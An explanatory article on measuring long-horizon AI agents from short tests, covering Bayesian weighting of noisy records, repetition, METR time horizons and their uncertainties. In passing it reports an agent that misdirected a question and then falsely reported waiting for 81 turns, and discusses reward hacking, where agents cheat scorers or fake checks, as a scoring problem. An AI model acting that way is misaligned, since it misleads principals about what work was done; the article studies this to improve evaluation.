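# Whether short-horizon evaluations can reveal the competence of long-horizon AI agents

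## What is a long-horizon agent, and what counts as a short test of one?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) together with tools, memory and surrounding software, acting over many steps towards a goal. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or placing an order. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness or scaffold, and any test of an agent tests both the model and the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, notes that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

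A long-horizon agent is an agent for work that takes a long time or whose results come late. The principal is the person or body that decides whether to rely on one. The principal can rarely watch a candidate do the whole job first, since by then the job would be over and newer agents would be available. So the decision rests on a short-horizon evaluation, a test much shorter than the work it is meant to inform about, or than the wait for that work's results. Short is relative here. RE-Bench, a standard set of research-engineering problems, allows up to eight hours per attempt, which is long for a benchmark but only about a thousandth of a year.

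### What is long about a long task?

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five meanings of "long horizon": the minimum number of actions the task requires, the number of stages that can be checked separately, the depth of the chain of stages that depend on one another, the duration of the run, and the amount of earlier history in the model's context. The list should also include human time, which is how long a skilled person would need, and outcome delay, which is the calendar time between an action and when anyone can observe its result.

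A task's length can be measured in actions, but the number of actions depends on which agent does the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to finish. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, however many a particular agent uses. A simple task is still short even if an agent spends fifty actions failing at one part of it.

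*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between required and realized length, and describes a run that shows why it matters. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected question changed anything outside the agent, and those two actions caused the failure.

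The amount of work in a task also doesn't determine how deeply its stages depend on one another. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent file renames with a database migration that starts with the schema (the description of what the tables hold), then moves to the storage code, the interface through which other programs request data, and finally those programs. A failed rename can be redone without affecting the other ninety-nine, but a wrong column in the schema spoils everything built on it. In the table below, the numbers of stages and the depths follow from that description, and the other entries are guesses at a typical case.

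| Sense of "long" | A hundred renames | A four-step migration |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest necessary actions | One, if a script does the lot | Dozens |
| Separately checkable stages | 100 | 4 |
| Depth of dependence | 1 | 4 |
| Duration of the run | Minutes | Hours |
| History that the agent needs | None | What every earlier step changed |
| Human time | A minute each | Days |
| Outcome delay | None | Perhaps weeks, until a rare kind of record turns up damaged |

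The renames have twenty-five times as many stages as the migration, but the migration is longer by the measures in the other rows. Even this comparison is too simple. If an agent does the renames one after another in a single conversation, the log of the first ninety is in the model's context during the ninety-first, so an early mistake can affect later work that doesn't logically depend on it.

A long horizon is a matter of accumulated history, which people often confuse with two properties of the system, context length and long-term memory. Context length is how much text the model can take in at once. Long-term memory is whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one. Chen and colleagues rightly treat both as independent of task length. A model may be able to read several novels at once and still begin each session with no information from the last.

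Task length has usually been measured in human time since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Developers also report results this way, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates an October success rate of 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on those that take four to eight. The hours describe the task's difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, the Berkeley organisation that publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. METR also doesn't count a batch of separate tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task because a thousand people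 could share them out, and by the same rule the hundred renames are a task of about a minute. Human time doesn't capture a task's structure, so two eight-hour tasks can differ in the number of stages, in depth, and in how soon a mistake comes to light.

Outcome delay can be long even when a task is short in every other respect. Signing a contract with a supplier takes one action and perhaps an afternoon of thought, but the signatory finds out a year later whether it was wise. Delay makes training harder, as well as testing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its successes, is harder to apply where success is "slow to confirm", such as in choosing a new research direction. If that is right, agents may well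 be weakest at tasks with delayed outcomes, which are also the tasks that short tests cover least well.

Long-horizon competence is the ability to produce good results in work whose outcome depends on many linked steps or becomes clear only after a long time.

### Three ways to make the test short

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to run it for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, answering customers and paying suppliers. She has only January to test it. She can shorten the test by giving the agent shorter tasks, running it for less time, or reducing how long she waits for the results.

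Shortening the tasks means replacing the year with many small jobs that resemble parts of it, such as two hundred customer complaints and reordering decisions. Most benchmarks work like this, and a big advantage is that the jobs can be repeated. METR runs an agent six times on each task in its suite, about a thousand runs in all, which no one could do with year-long tasks. But the jobs are no longer connected. Each one starts from a clean state that somebody prepared, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its decisions in earlier jobs.

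Letting the agent run the real shop for January preserves the connections between tasks. But it gives the owner only one run, which covers only the early part of the job, when the stock is fresh, the history is short and there are no old promises to customers. She could test later parts by using a checkpoint, a prepared state in the middle of a long task from which an agent can start. For example, the agent could start with the shop as it might stand on 1 September, with eight months of emails and a partly settled dispute with a supplier. Peng and colleagues warn that the preparation is part of the test. A tester who tidies the records, reveals the next goal or allows a fresh budget at each checkpoint is not measuring how an agent would perform if it had reached that point on its own.

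Her remaining option is to shorten the wait by using an early measurement, called a surrogate, in place of the late result. She might count how many January customers place a second order and treat that as a sign of the year's profit. This measures real work, but it is useful only if second orders still track profit once an agent is in charge of producing them.

### What stands between January and the year

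January's profit depends on the agent but also on things like a cold spell, a rival's sale, or a popular video that features one of the shop's products. Noise is the variation in results that does not come from the agent's ability, and one month gives the owner only one sample of it. Her prior is what she believes about the agent's ability before the test, and her posterior is what she believes after seeing the record. Suppose she thinks that one such agent in three is good enough, that a good one has a profitable January four times in five, and that a bad one has one half the time. After a profitable January, she should raise the probability that this agent is good enough from one in three to four in nine, which means it is still probably not good enough.

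An agent that usually succeeds at each step can still be likely to fail over a year, because the risk of failure accumulates. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent repairs completes all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), although the fourth repair is no harder than the first. For a shop that trades every day, a more convenient measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. With a constant hazard of 1% a day, an agent gets through a 30-day test 74% of the time and through 365 days less than 3% of the time. An agent that can repair its own mistakes will do better than this, and so will one with a watchful principal. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists the interval at which the principal attends as one of the quantities that make a long run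 difficult. An owner who checks the books every Friday divides the year into 52 short stretches, provided that whatever has gone wrong is visible by Friday.

Short tests can miss failures that take time to develop. For example, an agent running a shop from January to December might write a wrong delivery time into its notes in the spring and plan the Christmas stock around it. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In the shop, that would put the mistake in early March and its discovery in the autumn. The exact proportions are unreliable, though, because most of the runs studied were a few dozen steps or fewer and a language model did the annotation. One way to look for such effects is to measure the gap between what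 short stages predict and what full runs achieve, which Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual.

Other results will not have appeared by the end of January, even if the agent has made no mistake. Goods from a cheap new supplier may break in the summer. Customers who felt badly treated may not come back, and she will learn of it when orders are low next winter.

The agent, or the company that sells it, may also change its behavior because it will be judged on January's results. Deep discounts, for example, can improve sales in January but lead to a poor spring. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to game the trial, since a vendor who adjusts the product until trial months look good produces the same result. Economists study the human version as career concerns, the incentive to perform well now because others infer ability from past performance. AI testers already deal with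 a related but cruder problem, reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. METR's staff search their runs for it.

### Ranking, passing and forecasting

How much evidence the owner needs depends on what she has to decide. If she must take one of two agents, she needs only their order, and trying both in the same market can cancel part of the noise. If each agent's result has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of σ, and the two results have a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). That is 1.41σ when the results are uncorrelated and 0.63σ when ρ is 0.8. The gain may be modest in practice. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller". A ranking also doesn't show whether the better agent is any good.

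For a pass-or-fail decision, the owner needs to measure the agent's absolute level of performance, and the amount of testing this takes depends heavily on the success rate she requires. METR describes work that is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly and hard to spot. It estimates that measuring performance at 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete 300 independent tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. A perfect record on many fewer tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent is better than 99%. The tasks must also be nearly free of faults, because if 2% were broken, every agent would fail the test. An owner who would accept a two-in-three chance of a profit would need far less testing.

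A forecast is the most demanding case, because the owner now wants to know how large the profit will be and how far it might stray from that figure. Even present ability is hard to measure that precisely. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Those intervals cover tasks like the ones in METR's suite. METR's note calls extrapolating from them to months or years "fraught", because the tasks were self-contained while most months-long human work involves other people. No task included a back-and-forth with a person, so METR could not say whether an agent with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need a manager's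 usual feedback. According to Newsroom America, the update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks, which reduces the extrapolation but does not eliminate it. More testing of the same sort would not eliminate it for the shop either. The owner could run January a hundred times in a simulator and average away nearly all the noise, but would still have no observation of December.

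## How much can a short, noisy record say about ability?

Suppose that the shop's agent has a fixed level of ability and behaves the same whether or not anyone is judging it. (Effort that responds to judgement is the subject of the career-concerns models.) The simplest account of what the owner can learn from January then splits each month's result in two:

result = ability + noise

Both parts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each month brings fresh noise. It helps to count results in thousands of dollars of monthly profit above or below what an average agent of this kind would earn. Before the trial, the owner's best estimate of this agent's ability is then zero, and her prior has some variance (the square of the standard deviation). After n months, Bayes' rule gives her a new estimate:

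estimate = w × average result, where w = n / (n + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

The weight w is the fraction of the average result that she should attribute to ability rather than luck.

Suppose ability has a standard deviation of $1,000 a month across agents, so about two-thirds of them fall within $1,000 of the average, and monthly noise has a standard deviation of $2,000. In thousands of dollars, the variances are 1 and 4, so one month gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If the agent beats the average by $2,000 in January, the owner should expect it to beat the average by $400 in later months.

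| Months of record | Weight on the record | Remaining standard deviation of ability | Chance that the agent with the better record is the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | $890 | 65% |
| 12 | 0.75 | $500 | 83% |
| 36 | 0.90 | $320 | 90% |

The last column uses the formula ½ + arcsin(√w)/π to compare two agents whose luck is independent. January's results identify the better agent only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

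These figures depend only on the ratio of the two variances. If agents differed more, with a variance of 4, January's weight would be 0.50. The owner can estimate that variance from how earlier agents did in similar shops. Without such records she has to guess, and the guess matters most when the trial is short.

She can also reduce the noise by looking at more than the profit figure. If the agent's log shows that half of January's sales came from a video that happened to feature one product, she can take those sales out. If that halved the noise variance, January's weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. But reading the log of a long run takes a lot of work. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe software for it, built mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They try it on a single attempt at a machine-learning research project, which produced almost 13 million tokens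 (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They warn that long evaluations cost so much that testers can afford few repetitions, and that reading each run more closely does not make up for having too few runs.

### What repetition buys

Some of the noise comes from the agent itself. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. They tested each model in two harnesses and at two settings, running every configuration ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. Setting the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words) to zero did not remove the variation.

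For example, an agent repairing Django, a toolkit for building websites, wrote the same 93 tokens in two runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first wording led it to search one file and make the repair in the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and make a correct repair. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement between agents takes about nine full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. They expect more noise on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps in which to spread. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

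Repeating the same tasks reduces only this kind of noise. A tester who wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same sort also has to allow for the luck of having picked these ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. If the tester draws M tasks at random and runs each N times, then

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ N) ÷ M

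The variance between tasks measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks. As N grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays the same.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic. On about 80% of problems, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five, so running them again revealed little. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

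Agents seem to be more erratic than those models, which each wrote a single answer. One agent in the SWE-bench experiment averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were a random sample, the choice of tasks would contribute about another 1.5 points of uncertainty. Unlimited repetition would then narrow the interval by about 29%, more than for the single-answer models, but would still leave most of its width.

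### A hundred copies in the same January

Nobody can hire the same human manager a hundred times for one January, but a vendor can run a hundred copies of an AI agent in a hundred similar shops. The copies' average result is less noisy than one copy's result. With m copies,

variance of the mean = shared noise + individual noise ÷ m

Averaging across shops reduces the noise from events that affect only one shop, such as a difficult customer, but not from events that affect them all, such as a cold spell or a postal strike. Suppose that, of the monthly noise variance of 4, 1 is shared and 3 is individual. Ten copies reduce the noise variance of the mean to 1.3, which raises January's weight from 0.20 to 0.43. A hundred copies raise it to 0.49, and no number of copies can raise it above 0.50. A single copy reaches a weight of 0.50 after four months and 0.75 after twelve, provided that each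 month brings a new shared shock. Running copies in parallel for one month can therefore provide as much information as running a single copy for three months, but not as much as running it for twelve.

Copies also share the same model. If it overestimates the demand for swimwear in January, all hundred shops will overstock it. One could call this low ability or bad luck, depending on whether the same error would cost money in other months, but adding shops doesn't cancel it out either way. Simulated shops have a similar problem, because every run repeats any mistakes the simulator's designers made about customers.

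### When the agent changes

The weight of 0.90 after three years assumes that the agent in the third year is the one from the first. If ability drifts, old results lose value. Suppose that each month adds a random change with variance q to the agent's ability. A new result makes the owner more certain and the month's drift makes her less certain, until the two effects balance. With noise variance s, her variance just before each new result settles at

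V = ½(q + √(q² + 4qs))

and just after it at V − q. Take q = 0.02, which amounts over a year to a typical change of about $490 in monthly profit, or half the spread between agents. With s = 4, her variance then settles at 0.27. A fixed agent would bring her to that point after about eleven months, but with a drifting agent she gets no further even if she keeps records for ten years. The best estimate also discounts each result by about 7% a month, so one from ten months ago counts for half as much as the latest. If q is 0.1, she never knows more than she would from three months with a fixed agent.

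A model update is a sudden change of the same kind. After six months with a fixed agent, the owner's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.40. If the vendor then installs a new model, and its effect on the agent's ability in this shop has a variance of 0.5, her variance rises to 0.90, higher than at the end of January. The new model may well be better on average, and she should raise her estimate to reflect that, but she knows less about it. Keeping the old model has a drawback too, because newer ones may soon surpass it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on model leaderboards, counts 13 occasions in 2025 on which the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose. If an owner insisted on a twelve-month record, the agent would probably be outdated by the time she had it.

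### Skill that short tests do not reach

So far we have modeled January's result as the ability that matters plus noise. But trading well for a month may take different skills from trading well for a year. An agent can answer customers quickly and set good prices from day to day, yet be poor at keeping usable records or noticing that a supplier is slowly getting worse.

Call the two skills short and long, scale each to have a variance of 1 across agents, and let r be the correlation between them. Long-run skill then splits into a part that goes with short-run skill and a part that does not:

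long = r × short + √(1 − r²) × other

"Other" also has a variance of 1 and is independent of short-run skill. If the owner knew short-run skill exactly, the variance left in long-run skill would be 1 − r², which is 51% at r = 0.7.

More short tests cannot reduce this figure, because their results depend only on short-run skill and noise and so carry no information about "other". One noisy January, with a weight of 0.20, explains about 10% of the variance in long-run skill (0.49 × 0.20). A million such months, each starting afresh from a tidy shop, would explain 49%. To learn about the remainder, the owner needs a test whose result depends on it, perhaps one that starts from the September checkpoint with its eight months of emails. Milletarì and Kundu similarly say that more attempts at a benchmark cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

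A correlation of 0.7 is still useful. If the owner knew the short-run skill of two agents exactly and chose the more skilled one, she would get the better long-run agent about 75% of the time. In the simple model, where a year's results directly reflect the ability she cares about, watching each agent for a noisy year would get her the better one 83% of the time.

She is also unlikely to know r. To estimate it, she needs a group of agents with both short-test scores and long records. If she had ten such agents and found a correlation of 0.7, the usual approximation would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.92. The unexplained share of the variance could then be from 15% to 98%. And by the time the ten agents had finished a year's work, the correlation might be different for newer agents.

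### Fifteen years for a fund manager

Investors face this problem when they judge fund managers, whose ability matters over decades but whose yearly results are mostly noise. In 1966 the economist William Sharpe proposed judging mutual funds by the ratio of their average return to the standard deviation of that return. The Sharpe ratio now usually uses the return in excess of a safe investment such as cash. A fund that beats cash by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.5.

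Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, points out that this is an ordinary statistical test in disguise. The t-statistic, which measures how far an average lies from zero relative to its own uncertainty, is the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of observations. With yearly figures,

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

The usual 5% test requires t to exceed about 1.96. For a true ratio of 0.5, that takes (1.96/0.5)² years, or about 15. The manager still has only about a 50% chance of passing at that point, because luck pushes the measured ratio below the true one about half the time. Pav's figures imply that an 80% chance takes about 31 years.

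Dividing the same record into shorter periods does not make it better evidence of ability. A year of daily returns contains about 250 observations, but the ratio of the average return to its standard deviation is smaller for daily returns than for yearly returns by a factor of √250, which cancels the benefit of having more observations. For the same reason, the shop's daily sales figures do not make January equivalent to thirty-one trials, though they do help the owner estimate how large the noise is.

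The shop owner can judge an agent much sooner than the investor can judge a fund manager. If an agent earns $1,000 a month more than average, and luck has a standard deviation of $2,000 a month, the ratio is 0.5 per month. The owner would then need about 15 months of results, compared with 15 years for the fund manager. An AI agent that trades investments is in the same position as the fund manager.

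All these figures assume that each period's luck is independent of the last. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) shows that without independence, multiplying a monthly ratio by the square root of twelve doesn't generally give the correct yearly ratio. Pav gives a rough correction for returns where each period resembles the one before. If neighboring periods have a correlation of ν, the t-statistic is too large by a factor of √((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)). A shop's results probably are correlated from month to month, since unsold stock and angry customers carry over. With ν = 0.2, a year's record carries about as much information as eight independent months, and its weight in the learning model falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

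Assuming a bell curve is more dangerous. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, Bailey and López de Prado calculate how long a record must be to show that a Sharpe ratio exceeds a given threshold, and find that rare large losses increase the required length. Suppose the agent saves $500 a month by skipping safety checks on imported goods, and that this leads to a $15,000 recall once every 24 months on average. The recalls cost an average of $625 a month, so the policy loses $125 a month in the long run. Yet it has a 96% chance of getting through January without a recall and a 60% chance of getting through a year without one. A year without a recall would look like twelve months of steady gains with no noise. The formula for w would then give the record far too much weight, because the owner would have estimated the noise from a period that included no recalls.

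The 5% test is optional. An owner who must pick an agent today should pick the one with the highest estimate, even if its record has a weight of 0.20. Whether she should keep testing instead depends on how much she would lose by waiting.

### The best of ten

If the owner tries ten agents in January and keeps the one with the best result, she is selecting for luck as well as ability. Suppose all ten come from the population described earlier and their noise is independent. Their results then have a variance of 5 (1 from ability and 4 from noise) and a standard deviation of $2,240. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's result will typically be about $3,440 above average. The weight on one month is still 0.20, so the winner's expected ability is only about $690 above average.

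Testing a hundred agents would raise the winning result to about $5,600 and the winner's expected ability to about $1,120. The wider search finds a better agent, but the winning result rises five times as much as the ability does. The original winner's expected result in February, its second month, is $690. The owner could easily mistake the $2,750 drop for a sign that the agent has started to go wrong, although nothing about it has changed.

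Multiplying a score's lead over the average by w is a form of shrinkage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that repeatedly try out changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. It compares the rule to an equation from animal breeding, where the offspring of the best-measured animals keep only the heritable part of their parents' lead. The paper also shows that luck can distort the result even with only one candidate, if that candidate has to reach a pass mark. If the shop tests an agent that is truly $2,000 a month worse than the present arrangement, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of $2,000, the agent will appear to be an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear better by $1,050 on average, an overestimate of about $3,050.

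Public leaderboards compare far more than ten candidates. In the snapshot that *SOTA or Luck?* analyses, SWE-bench Verified had 173 models, and two tied for first at 79.2%. The paper's 80% intervals, which account for sampling luck, put each leader's true rank between first and sixth, and 13 models had overlapping intervals. The bias also extends down the table, since among models of equal ability, those near the top have inflated scores and those near the bottom have scores that are too low.

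Shrinkage corrects for this only if the owner has the right prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study the problem in online experiments at Meta, where the same data are used to pick the winning version of a product and to estimate how good it is. They note that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. If the shop owner wrongly believed that ability had a variance of 4, she would give January's result a weight of 0.50 and expect $1,720 a month from an agent that will deliver about $690. February's result for the winner alone is free of the selection bias and requires no prior, but it has a standard deviation of $2,000.

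## How is performance on long tasks measured today?

An ordinary benchmark measures the share of its problems that a model solves, and as Lee points out, there is no obvious way to compare scores on different benchmarks. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale based on how long they take humans.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

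METR begins with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering and machine-learning research. The first version of its suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the method, counts 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take about a minute to 30 hours, and seven research problems from RE-Bench that take at least eight hours. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, without breaking any of the program's functions.

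METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. If nobody has done a task against the clock, METR estimates the time. The agent attempts each task several times, which gives a success rate per task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks to nearly zero on the longest:

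success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

For example, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These two points determine the rest of the curve and imply a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third.

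| Human time for the task | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The last row lies beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. (Survival models, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines, offer another shape.)

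Because the curve is so flat, the measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and notes that the chart gives no data at 95% or 99%. If the fitted curve held that far up, Opus 4.5 would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about 22 seconds. That figure is too extrapolated to trust, but it shows that a 50% horizon of several hours is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do reliably.

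### What a horizon of five hours doesn't mean

A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours, or that it has an even chance at any job that would take a person that long. The suite contains mostly software tasks, so the shop owner can't infer from it how an agent would deal with a supplier.

Even within software, a 50% success rate can describe two quite different agents. One has a 50% chance of completing any given five-hour task, while the other always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on shorter programming problems, most results looked like the second kind. The difference matters to a principal with one particular job in mind. She may find the agent very reliable if the job is in the half it can do, but otherwise letting it try again won't help.

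### The latest results

Lee puts the 50% horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. Lee's figures for later models are four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds a set of longer tasks, TH2. The rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary that relies on The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also puts the doubling time of the horizon at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

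A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, but it is not obviously a new acceleration. In January 2026, METR had already calculated doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

The update also tested models on work that calls for judgment, where they did much worse. Newsroom America describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. It reports that the researchers found none of them useful, although press reports differ on how close the best came. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

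These tests are more relevant to the owner's problem than another doubling of the horizon would be. Scoring an argument is quick, so the models' trouble with it can't come from the length of the work, but may come from the lack of a clear right answer to train on. The value of a new evaluation becomes clear only after people have used it for a while, so METR had to rely on its researchers' opinions as an early substitute for the real outcome. These are only two tests, on subjects very different from shopkeeping, but deciding whether to trust a new supplier is probably more like judging an argument than speeding up a program.

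### Why long tasks strain the method

METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. If an agent solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls, so the estimate has a lower bound but hardly any upper bound. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The suite has always had few long tasks. METR (2026) released a larger version, TH1.1, in January with 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours and only five take at least 16. With so few tasks, luck matters a lot. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of five tasks has a 38% chance of passing at least four or at most one. The shorter tasks help to estimate the curve, but only if its logistic shape is right. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from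 about 14½ hours to eight or 20.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new interval was still wide, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Also, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

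Changing the suite changes the results for old models too. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing the harness, the software around the model, had a smaller effect. On identical tasks, it moved the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78, well inside the intervals for both.

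The statistical method also matters more when agents approach the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less because the suite contained plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

Timing people on longer tasks, the obvious remedy, is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone willing to spend a month on it. At the same rate, timing one person on a year's work of 2,000 hours would cost at least $100,000.

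### How cheating changes the score

When METR finds a run with reward hacking (cheating), it can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. On long tasks, this choice can affect the estimate more than any other factor. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these runs.

A range this large doesn't require a huge amount of cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. The example below estimates the horizon from these attempts alone, using a curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.5.

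| Treatment of the three cheats | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 68 hours |

The success rate less than doubles from the first row to the last, but the horizon rises more than eightfold. When the curve is flat, a small change in its height moves the crossing point far along the horizontal axis.

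How to score runs in which the agent cheats depends on what the principal wants to know. The shop owner should count them as failures, because an agent that fakes a stock check has not checked the stock. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do with better training might prefer to leave those runs out, but that probably overstates the agent's ability, since it has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise complete. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the agent satisfies the scorer, which is useful to the owner mainly as a warning.

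### Are the human times right?

Most of the mid-length tasks come from a collection called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, primarily through its employees' professional networks. The time-horizon study took human completion times from 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin's main complaint is that nobody can generalize from three people in one social circle to software engineers at large.

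The engineers' shared background is a bigger problem than their small number. Random differences between individuals partly cancel out over 97 tasks, but anything that METR's contacts have in common does not. If the engineers took twice as long as typical programmers on every task, each horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would also distort the trend.

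Witkin also thinks that paying people by the hour encouraged them to work slowly, which would inflate every horizon. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, but whoever completed a task fastest also got a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task that took four hours on average, an engineer on $80 an hour could earn a $320 bonus by finishing first, or $80 by taking an extra hour. Engineers with no hope of finishing first still had a reason to work slowly, so the net effect is unclear.

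METR acknowledged that about a third of HCAST's tasks have solutions on the internet, where developers collect training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks used in the time-horizon study. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. An agent that has seen the answer will look more capable than it is, and because only some tasks are affected, the error won't be the same at every task length.

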